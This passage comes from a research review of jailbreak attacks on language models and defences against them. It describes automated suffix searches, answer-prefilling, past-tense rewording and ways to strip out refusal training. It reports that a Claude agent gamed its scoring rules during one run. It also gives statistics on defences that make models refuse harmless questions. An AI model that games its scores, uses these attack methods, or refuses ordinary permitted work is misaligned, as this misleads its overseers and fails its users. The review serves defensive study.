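The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. They rarely came up with new ideas, and those were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. In a separate exercise, the team compared agents that had the whole library with agents that started from a single method but could still use the internet. The task was to force a small model to output random text, scored by an error measure on which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it, while GPT-5.5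 reached 1.06 and 6.03 respectively. Kimi K2.6, another of the agents tested, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on this task. These results suggest that the agents depended heavily on earlier human work, but that gives defenders only limited reassurance because the published methods are available to anyone.

Late in one run against the safety classifier, the Claude agent began to game the scoring rules, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This improved its score on the request it was practising on, but not on the held-out requests. Experiments of this kind therefore need held-out requests and somebody to read what the agent did.

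The agent-written programs also defeated Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in a document or web page that the model is processing. The agents had developed their programs on smaller, unrelated models. In a test with 50 instructions, the best of these programs made Meta-SecAlign output a harmless word chosen by the attacker every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier method after careful tuning. Because the target word was trivial, this is weak evidence about whether the programs could elicit dangerous answers, but it is stronger evidence about how well Meta's training resists prompt injection.

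### How far the results extend

Automated search clearly no longer needs a skilled person for each attempt. One set of instructions was enough for 2,520 conversations, and one agent could produce a hundred versions of a search program. What the experiments don't show is an unlimited supply of jailbreaks for any model. Hagendorff and colleagues used 70 requests and *Claudini* 40, and success on a few dozen requests doesn't make a universal jailbreak. The agents in *Claudini* developed some of their programs on other models, but running any of the programs requires the weights of the model under attack, which rules out a direct attack on a classifier that a company keeps on its own servers. (The UK AI Security Institute has automated an attack on deployed classifiers without such access.)

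The targets are also older models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet from 2025. Davies's team needed much longer to break a newer model, so rates measured on older models may not hold for new ones. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) also note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that a model trained to jailbreak one target often does poorly against newer ones.

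Their own experiment is the best available guide to what happens as both sides improve. They removed the refusals of 22 open models, used them as attackers in over 600 pairings with 29 targets, and gave each attack up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate AI judge scored the answers. Success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fell steeply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. If $a$ and $t$ are the two scores as fractions, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the typical relationship was

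$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]-0.79.$$

An attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%, but on 7% against one that scores 82%.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from their results that there is an "alignment regression", in which more capable models erode the safeguards of others. But the evidence from Panfilov and colleagues suggests that this is a danger mainly for models that stay in service while attackers improve. A new model benefits from its own gains in capability, while a developer with an older model has reason to retest it whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

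Individual models can depart from the trend the formula describes. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than their test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect intensive safety training was the reason, and add that the Llama 2 models are also known for refusing harmless questions. This suggests that developers can make a model more resistant than its general capability would predict, at least against these attacks, but the training may cause too many false refusals to be attractive. Later Llama models returned to the trend. New kinds of attack can also shift the curve, so its forecasts hold only while current methods remain typical.

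None of these studies provides evidence about who would use the methods. Even if an attack is cheap, criminals may prefer an open model without refusals. Reports of criminal use are a separate kind of evidence.

### When the bypass spoils the answer

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still give the attacker a bad answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly. Under two attacks that disguised the request and the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the first attack left the model not far above chance.

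Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had already turned this loss into a measure. It is hard to mark instructions for a weapon, because few people can tell good ones from bad ones and the comparison requires a version of the model without refusals. They avoided both problems by training or instructing models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbreaking those models. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $U$ its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, the tax is

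$$\text{JTax}=\frac{B-U}{B}.$$

The researchers tested eight attacks and found that the loss of accuracy, relative to a model's normal score, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second AI model rewrote the request. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of school mathematics problems right, and a 91% loss under one such attack would leave it with about 8%. The researchers also reworded arithmetic problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training would make it refuse them. Two attacks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. On one problem reworded to involve smuggling, a jailbroken model gave detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

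Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. The reduction was about as large for Llama 3.1 405B as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite for Anthropic's models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of biology and science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The two findings may be compatible. When a second model rewrites a question, it may drop or change something the target needs, and a better target can't restore it. Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks kept the question intact but often encoded it, and stronger models are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues also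 took the best result from ten ways of asking for the answer, as a determined attacker would.

Adversarial suffixes like those from 2023 barely reduced the performance of any of the Claude models, presumably because they leave the request in plain words. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which adds text before the question, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. However, they measured the drop in performance whether or not a jailbreak would get through, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers.

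The loss was greater on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average under some of the same jailbreaks. Attackers may therefore lose very little when they want a fact, but a good deal when they need the model to carry out a long piece of work.

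## Experiments on training models to refuse more reliably

Some early Llama models resisted attacks unusually well but were known for refusing harmless questions. Researchers have looked for training methods that give the resistance without the false refusals. They have mostly worked with open models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems.

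### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced much of the brittleness of refusals to the opening of the answer. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same words cut the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and a base model follows that pattern.

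Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal likely at the start. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base version at every position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to an instruction $x$:

$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained and base models' next-token predictions differ, given the same harmful answer so far. For both Llama and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

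Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, there is hardly any harmful text left to penalise.

Several different attacks work by changing how the model's answer begins. Some services let users write the beginning of the answer themselves. When Qi and colleagues supplied harmful openings of increasing length, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Searches for adversarial suffixes usually aim only to produce an agreeable opening. Repeated sampling works because one answer in many happens to open without a refusal. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the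 predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

The obvious remedy is to teach the model to refuse from the middle of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. If $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer to the request $P$, and $r$ is a refusal, the objective is in outline

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid P,h_{\le k})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

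Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term makes a refusal likely even after $k$ harmful tokens. The second protects capability by penalising the model for moving away from good answers $y$ to harmless questions $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Qi and colleagues report that the deeper training often improved robustness to common attacks.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models were also better than the others at resisting attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

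*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless text deep into an answer. The signal is weak at ordinary tokens but very clear if the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. It also grows clearer as the harmful text gets longer. A model that is complying with a harmful request may therefore already contain the information it needs to stop, and the difficulty is getting that information to affect what it writes.

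### Fine-tuning on refusals and harmless chat

The simplest kind of hardening is to collect jailbreaks, write a refusal for each, and train the model on them together with ordinary conversations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(P,r)}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid P)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training includes ordinary conversations $(x,y)$ to preserve capability. In practice, $\lambda$ depends on the mixture of refusals and harmless examples. If 5% of the examples are refusals, there are 19 harmless examples for each refusal, and if 30% are refusals, there are about 2.3.

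Many models refuse a harmful request but comply when the attacker rewords it in the past tense. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tried both mixtures against this known weakness. They measured false refusals with a hard subset of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows two of their four models, with results for their own method, ASGuard, in the last row for each.

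| Model and training | Past-tense attack success | False refusals (OR-Bench) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 51% | 12.9% | 74.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 5% refusals | 47% | 38.8% | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 30% refusals | 0% | 98.5% | 74.1% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, unmodified | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 5% refusals | 0% | 89.0% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 30% refusals | 0% | 94.9% | 65.1% |
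| ASGuard | 19% | 88.0% | 72.2% |

Training Qwen on a small amount of refusals tripled false refusals and barely affected the attack, while a large amount stopped the attack but made the model refuse nearly every borderline question. Gemma lost much of its measured knowledge, and lost more with the mixture that contained more ordinary chat. A large share of harmless examples therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

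ASGuard tries to repair only the parts of the model that cause the weakness. Park and colleagues looked at attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. They compared the model's internal activity when the rewording worked and when it failed, and picked out the heads that mattered only in the successful attacks. For each such head $j$ they learned a set of multipliers $s_j$ for its output, with all of the model's own weights frozen, by minimising

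$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r\mid P;\theta,\{s_j\})\big].$$

They then kept these multipliers fixed and fine-tuned the weights on refusals, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on the faulty heads. Finally, they removed the multipliers.

The stated objectives contain no separate term for harmless requests. The multipliers change only a few heads, which is meant to preserve capability, but this wasn't always enough. With the multipliers alone, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 50.3%. Fine-tuning the original weights with the multipliers in place, then removing the multipliers, produced a model that scored 72.2% again.

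On the other two models, ASGuard cut attack success from 42% to 8% (Llama-3.1-8B) and from 28% to 9% (OLMo-2-7B), again with no loss on MMLU. False refusals rose on all four models, from 28.9% to 66.8% on Llama and from 43.5% to 69.2% on OLMo, although Park and colleagues present the method as minimising them. The increase was usually smaller than with fine-tuning on the 30% mixture. The team used the same 100 harmful requests to find the heads, train the multipliers and test the result, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The protection may still generalise to other attacks, since adversarial suffixes succeeded 1% of the time on the Llama model hardened against past-tense requests, compared with 15% before.

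Fine-tuning Llama against adversarial suffixes made it more resistant to those attacks but more permissive in general, Park and colleagues found. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 15% to 2%, and false refusals fell from 28.9% to 2.3%. But the model also refused fewer openly toxic requests, down from 88.5% to 66.1%. Tests using only suffix attacks and harmless questions would have missed this decline.

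### Adversarial training, in the text and inside the model

Fine-tuning on a fixed collection teaches a model about attacks that somebody has already found. Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, keeps looking for new ones. If $A$ is the set of changes an attacker may make to a request, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(P,r)}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\,-\log p_\theta(r\mid a(P))\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

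The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change $a$ that makes refusal least likely. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with that change. The $\lambda$ term again protects ordinary answers.

With text, the inner step takes a lot of compute because each training example needs its own automated search. The Claudini experiment allowed at least five minutes of a high-end chip's time per string. At five minutes each, a single pass through 10,000 examples would take that chip about 35 days. The strings also become less effective as the model changes, so the search has to start again. The model learns to resist only the kinds of change that $A$ includes.

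Latent adversarial training, a method from 2024, avoids the search through text by altering the numbers inside the model. Let $h(P)$ be the model's internal activity, or activations, after reading a request. The attack is now a small disturbance $\delta$ of these activations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}-\log p_\theta\big(r\mid h(P)+\delta\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

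A model's activations vary continuously, so a program can calculate which disturbance to them most weakens refusal instead of trying one token after another. In principle, training against these disturbances also protects against attacks nobody has thought of, if they affect the model similarly. But a disturbance may also produce activations that closely resemble those from harmless requests, and the model would then learn to refuse harmless requests too.

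Circuit breakers, also from 2024, dispense with the inner attack. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, describe them as fine-tuning that reroutes the activations for harmful material to an unrelated region. If $h_0$ denotes the original model's activations and $h_\theta$ those of the model in training, the objective for harmful texts $z$ and harmless texts $x$ is roughly

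$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\max(0,\cos(h_\theta(z),h_0(z)))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|\big].$$

The first term of the training loss rotates the activations for harmful text to right angles with their original direction, after which the model can no longer continue the text sensibly. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged.

Both methods did well against attacks in later tests but had a serious drawback. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, ran six families of jailbreak against three models and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Average scores were 15 to 60 for the unprotected models, 4 to 6 with circuit breakers and 5 to 7 with latent adversarial training. The next table shows how the models handled harmless but borderline questions from OR-Bench.

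| False refusals | Unprotected | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-v2-7B | 1.7% | 83.3% | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.6% | 35.5% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

Ordinary capability tests showed little sign of this. On Llama and Mistral, neither of the two older methods lowered scores by more than three points on any of the three tests (reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics). Either method lowered Qwen's mathematics score by about five points.

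Chen and colleagues were comparing their own method with rival ones, and had trained it partly on 500 questions from OR-Bench, which may have helped it in this test. Park and colleagues got quite different results for circuit breakers on the same Qwen model. False refusals barely rose, from 12.9% to 13.1%, but past-tense attacks still succeeded 47% of the time, almost as often as before. On Llama-3.1-8B, their circuit breakers stopped every past-tense attack but raised false refusals from 28.9% to 84.8%. The most likely explanation is that the method affects some models more strongly than others, and that when the effect is strong enough to stop the attack, the model usually refuses more borderline questions too. OLMo was a partial exception, since the attack success rate fell from 28% to 20% with no rise in false refusals.

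The method that Chen and colleagues propose leaves the model's weights alone and shifts its activations while it runs. A small network $f$ gives a score to every internal state, and the system moves the state in the direction in which the score rises fastest, $\nabla f$, towards the region where the model refuses. Training alternates between two steps. An attack step looks for shifts that turn a refusing state into a complying one, without using any known jailbreak, and a defence step adjusts $f$ to push such states back. The term that protects capability is

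$$L_b=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\text{harmless}}\big[\|\nabla f(h)\|^2\big].$$

If the gradient is zero at a harmless state, the system leaves that state alone and the answer doesn't change. Chen and colleagues gave this term a very large weight, yet false refusals rose from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral. They also tested the defence on Mistral against suffix searches aimed at the defended system. The harmfulness score was 63.3 with no defence and 7.1 with the defence and older suffixes. It rose to 12.6 when the search targeted the defended model, and to 15.5 when the search also took account of $f$.

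### Making a disguised request look like a plain one

A model may refuse a plain request but answer a disguised version of it. Activation consistency training tries to extend the model's existing refusal to the disguised version. Shah and colleagues adapted the method to reasoning models after other researchers had introduced it for ordinary chat models.

Each training example is a plain harmful request $p$ and a disguised version $p'$ that got past the original model. The wording of the two usually has nothing in common, but both end with the same half-dozen tokens, the fixed markers that close the user's message and open the assistant's turn. The training makes the activations at those positions match:

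$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|h_\theta(p')[\ell,t]-h_0(p)[\ell,t]\big\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers of the model, $T$ is the set of shared positions and $h_0$ belongs to a frozen copy of the original model. Just before it starts to answer, the model is then in nearly the same state as if the user had asked the plain question, and it refuses. The objective contains no definition of harm, so the method can't produce refusals that the original model lacked.

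To protect capability, the researchers add $\lambda L_{\text{benign}}$, the same loss with the same harmless request on both sides. This term penalises any change in how the model processes such requests. Each model's training set contained about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless instructions.

Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, and allowed each attacker up to 40 attempts per request.

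| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

These results are impressive for so little training data and against an attacker that had adapted to the defence. Most of the hardened models stay within a few points of the originals, as Shah and colleagues say, but GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 7.9 points. Its share of wrong answers therefore rose by nearly half, from 16.9% to 24.8%. Some of that drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because the test counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

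A related method trains the model to respond to the disguised request with the same reasoning and full answer that it gave to the plain one. This lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.4 points but protected less well, with attacks succeeding 1% to 57% of the time. Shah and colleagues found the reason by replacing the hardened models' reasoning with reasoning that argued for compliance. Models trained on whole answers often complied, while those trained on activations refused at least 98% of the time. Qwen3-8B still refused all 82 requests when the first sentence of a harmful answer was also supplied. Qi and colleagues had called for this kind of deep refusal, and Shah and colleagues achieved it by training only on the few positions before the answer begins.

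Shah and colleagues didn't run XSTest (another collection of harmless questions that sound harmful) or OR-Bench on the hardened models, so the effect on false refusals is unknown. They also didn't test suffix searches that use the model's weights, and they warn that such attacks may get through. When they used the same method to defend against prompt injection, adaptive attacks still succeeded on 37% of test cases for GPT-OSS-20B and 96% for Gemma.

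Anyone who has the weights can also remove the protection easily. In Qwen3-8B, the training had shifted the activations almost entirely in one direction. Adding that shift to the original model made it refuse every jailbreak, along with 20.7% of harmless requests. Subtracting it from the hardened model lowered the refusal rate on jailbreaks to 1.2%. The same experiment worked on the smaller Qwen model, though with more false refusals, and worked only partly on the other three models.

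### Intervening while the model writes

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, claim to improve on both measures at once, with no training at all. Their method watches the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If a model spreads its attention over a set $K$ of earlier tokens with weights $p_i$, the normalised entropy

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log|K|}\sum_{i\in K}p_i\log p_i$$

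is near 0 when the attention is concentrated on a few tokens and near 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM records the average entropy $H_{\text{base}}$ while the model reads the prompt, and then, at each step $t$ of the answer, calculates

$$\Delta H_t=H_t-H_{\text{base}}-\delta.$$

A persistently high $\Delta H_t$ drives up a running signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1. One layer of the model normally adds an update $R_t$ to the internal state. TERM multiplies this update, at the most recent positions, by

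$$\omega_t=\operatorname{clip}(1-\beta C_t,\,-1,\,1).$$

When the signal is weak, $\omega_t$ is close to 1 and the model works almost normally. A stronger signal shrinks the update or reverses it.

Two features protect harmless requests. The method compares attention with the prompt's own baseline, since some harmless prompts naturally produce diffuse attention, and the margin $\delta$ absorbs small increases. Neither feature turns the intervention off entirely, because $C_t$ never falls to exactly zero once the answer has begun. Dang and colleagues also point out that harmless answers can produce a sustained rise in entropy, and that the signal does not by itself show that an answer is harmful.

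Tests of TERM covered three main models, seven families of jailbreak and two collections of harmless questions, and compared it with seven other defences that work while the model runs. TERM reportedly had a better average defence rate and fewer false refusals than the other defences on all three models, with average defence rates of 97.00% and 98.43% on two of them. If these results hold up, TERM would be an exception to the pattern in the other experiments. So far the evidence comes from one team's tests, and it is unclear why diffuse attention should be a reliable sign of a jailbreak. An attacker who knew about the method would have reason to look for jailbreaks that leave attention unchanged.

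### Stopping one attack and missing another

An average over several attacks can hide a defence's weakness against one of them. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with each of 16 defences, using 50 harmful requests. One defence puts example refusals into the prompt. With it, adversarial suffixes succeeded 0% of the time, but AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable jailbreaks, succeeded 66% of the time.

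Suffixes also failed every time against the unprotected model, so the 0% success rate can't be credited to the defence. Park and colleagues measured 15% on the same model, which shows how much the result depends on the search. The defence did stop another attack, which puts requests into code, cutting its success rate from 40% to 0%. It did very little against AutoDAN, which succeeded on 76% of requests without the defence and 66% with it. With only 50 requests, that difference could easily be chance.

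Defences that learn from examples of attacks have the same problem, as Chen and colleagues found with AlphaSteer, an earlier method for shifting activations. When a version for Mistral was trained only on suffix attacks, suffixes scored 8.8 on the 100-point harmfulness scale, while five unfamiliar kinds of attack averaged 32.3. Adding AutoDAN to the training cut AutoDAN's score from 35.8 to 1.9, but the average for the other four fell only from about 31 to 29. Each new family of attacks seemed to need its own training examples. A re-test of twelve published defences went further by adapting the attack to each one.

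Hagendorff and colleagues had not measured the side effects of their short reminder to refuse harmful requests. Mia and colleagues tested a similar reminder on Llama-3.1-8B. It cut the average success of the nine attacks from 34% to 6%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 8.0% to 22.0%. On Qwen3.5-4B, false refusals rose from 2.4% to 4.8%. They also tested erase-and-check, a defence with a mathematical guarantee against short suffixes, which refused 46.8% of the harmless questions on Llama and 2.8% on Qwen. On Llama, it still let through 46% of the AutoDAN attacks, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

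Two of the 16 defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, refused all the harmless questions in XSTest, as configured in this study. Robust Aligned still failed against 24% of the attacks that disguise a request as a programming task.

### What the benchmarks count

XSTest consists of 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones. The harmless ones share words or phrasing with forbidden requests, like the earlier example about killing a process in Linux, so they test whether a model reacts to wording or meaning. The collection is small, so the rise from 2.4% to 4.8% for the reminder on Qwen is a difference of six questions.

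OR-Bench is much larger, and the subset that Park and colleagues used contains about 1,000 questions chosen for their difficulty, so a false refusal rate of 70% on it does not mean that the model turns away 70% of its users. If one request in a hundred were of this kind, the rise from 12.9% to 70.5% that ASGuard caused on Qwen would add about six refusals per 1,000 requests. But nurses, security researchers and crime writers would get most of those refusals, and the model might become nearly useless to them. The effect on any real service depends on what its users ask, which none of these studies measured.

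MMLU tests knowledge of 57 school, university and professional subjects with four-option questions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, each with a single number as its answer, and tests whether a model can get several steps right in a row. Both are easy to mark and reveal the worst losses of capability, such as Gemma's fall from 72.2% to 43.1%.

MMLU scores also depend on how the test is run. A common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, without having it write a reply. A model that refuses almost everything in conversation can still get its usual score this way, which may be why fine-tuned Qwen kept 74.1% on MMLU while refusing 98.5% of the borderline questions. Shah and colleagues had their models write out an answer, took the letter from that, and counted refusals as errors, so their losses aren't directly comparable with those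 of Park and colleagues.

None of the four benchmarks requires a long piece of work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a defence caused a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 steps. A test with one-step answers would show a loss of 0.1%, which nobody would notice. A program or report that took 2,000 steps would contain at least one such mistake with a probability of

$$1-0.999^{2000}\approx 86\%.$$

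A method like TERM, which can alter the model's internal state at every token, would need testing on answers of that length. Dang and colleagues did include AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers. This is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice exam.

Creative work is even harder to test, because a model can accept a request and do it badly. If a hardened model agreed to write a murder mystery but left out the murder, XSTest would count that as a success. Mia and colleagues tried to measure this kind of loss by having another AI model grade the answers to XSTest's harmless questions. One defence, Aligner, uses a second model to revise each answer for safety. On Qwen3.5-4B it raised false refusals only from 2.4% to 6.8%, but the score for answer quality fell from 67.3% to 47.6%. Rewording each request before it reached the model, which was among the most effective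 defences in the attack tests on Llama, cut the quality score on Qwen to 28.5%. Most of the studies of hardened models don't report a quality score, even for short answers.

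## Safety classifiers: developers' tests and production traffic

Training a model to refuse more reliably can damage its answers in ways that short tests miss. Developers can avoid that risk by leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate program to check its traffic. The program reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. If it allows the exchange, the user gets the same answer that the unprotected model would have given. However, the program also blocks some harmless exchanges, and it uses computing power on every exchange even though hardly any are attacks.

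### Filters for unnatural text

The simplest filters make no attempt to recognise harm. They look for text that a person would be very unlikely to write, using a measure called perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. Suppose an attacker takes an ordinary 20-token request with this perplexity and adds a meaningless 20-token suffix, in which each token has a probability of 1 in 50,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then $\sqrt{20\times 50{,}000}=1{,}000$, and a filter that blocks everything above 500 would stop it. A jailbreak written as a story or role-play gets through because its sentences are about as predictable as those of any other prompt.

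Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that nearly 90% of the suffix prompts they generated had a perplexity above 1,000, measured with the small model GPT-2. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or a language other than English. A suffix makes a prompt longer, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it detected 355 of 359 suffix prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

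A long prompt can hide a short suffix. If the request in the example had 180 ordinary tokens instead of 20, the perplexity of the whole prompt would be only about 44. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested a filter that measures perplexity separately in each stretch of ten tokens. With five small open models, both this filter and the plain one caught practically every suffix from the attack that Zou and colleagues had published that summer. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token version flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues thought turning away so many users was untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of blocking them.

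Jain and colleagues also tested the filter adaptively, by making the search look for strings that were both effective and low in perplexity. The search did this poorly. In the most successful variant, about a third of the strings got past the ten-token filter, and the attack worked only about half the time even without a filter. They noted that better search methods might change this, and later methods such as GASP do produce readable strings. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 with hostile instructions hidden in emails. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a perplexity filter caught 75% of the unreadable strings from one automated search and none of the readable ones from another. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources and ran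 a perplexity filter at five different thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 test records, which cover the same 100 prompts at each threshold for each of six models.

A filter can also be trained to recognize suffixes and remove them. The one in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses one small model to split the prompt into sentence-like segments and another to label each segment as ordinary or adversarial. It then relabels as ordinary any flagged segment that stands alone between ordinary ones, since real suffixes rarely appear there. It deletes the segments that are still flagged and passes the rest of the prompt to the main model. Khachaturov and Mullins trained the filter on 419,429 machine-made suffixes and 52,000 ordinary instructions.

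The attacker got 20 suffixes per request, and an attack counted as a success if any of them worked. The filter cut the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 81.1% to 1.8%, or from 93.1% to 4.0% with suffixes from a newer generator. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.9%. GPT-3.5 still gave harmful answers to 16.9% of requests, down from 92.1%, although the abstract claims a reduction to below 4%. In one case the filter removed most of the suffix, but the two innocent-looking words that remained were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The test suffixes also came from the same family of generators as the training data, so the results may not hold for other kinds of suffix.

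The filter takes little compute because its two models total 387 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the model they protect, and process each prompt once. With the filter in place, accuracy on school mathematics changed little (−1.0% to +0.8%), but accuracy on two sentence-completion tests fell by 3.0% to 5.1%, perhaps because unfinished sentences look more like attack text than ordinary requests do. The filter only deletes text, so the main model must still refuse the bare request, and the filter gives no protection against a jailbreak without a suffix.

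### Training data from a list of rules

To catch fluent jailbreaks, a classifier has to respond to what a text means, and training one takes many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Real examples are scarce, especially for attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to generate artificial ones. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of principles that defines which kinds of content are allowed and which are not. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many requests and answers of each kind. To add variety, the researchers translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.

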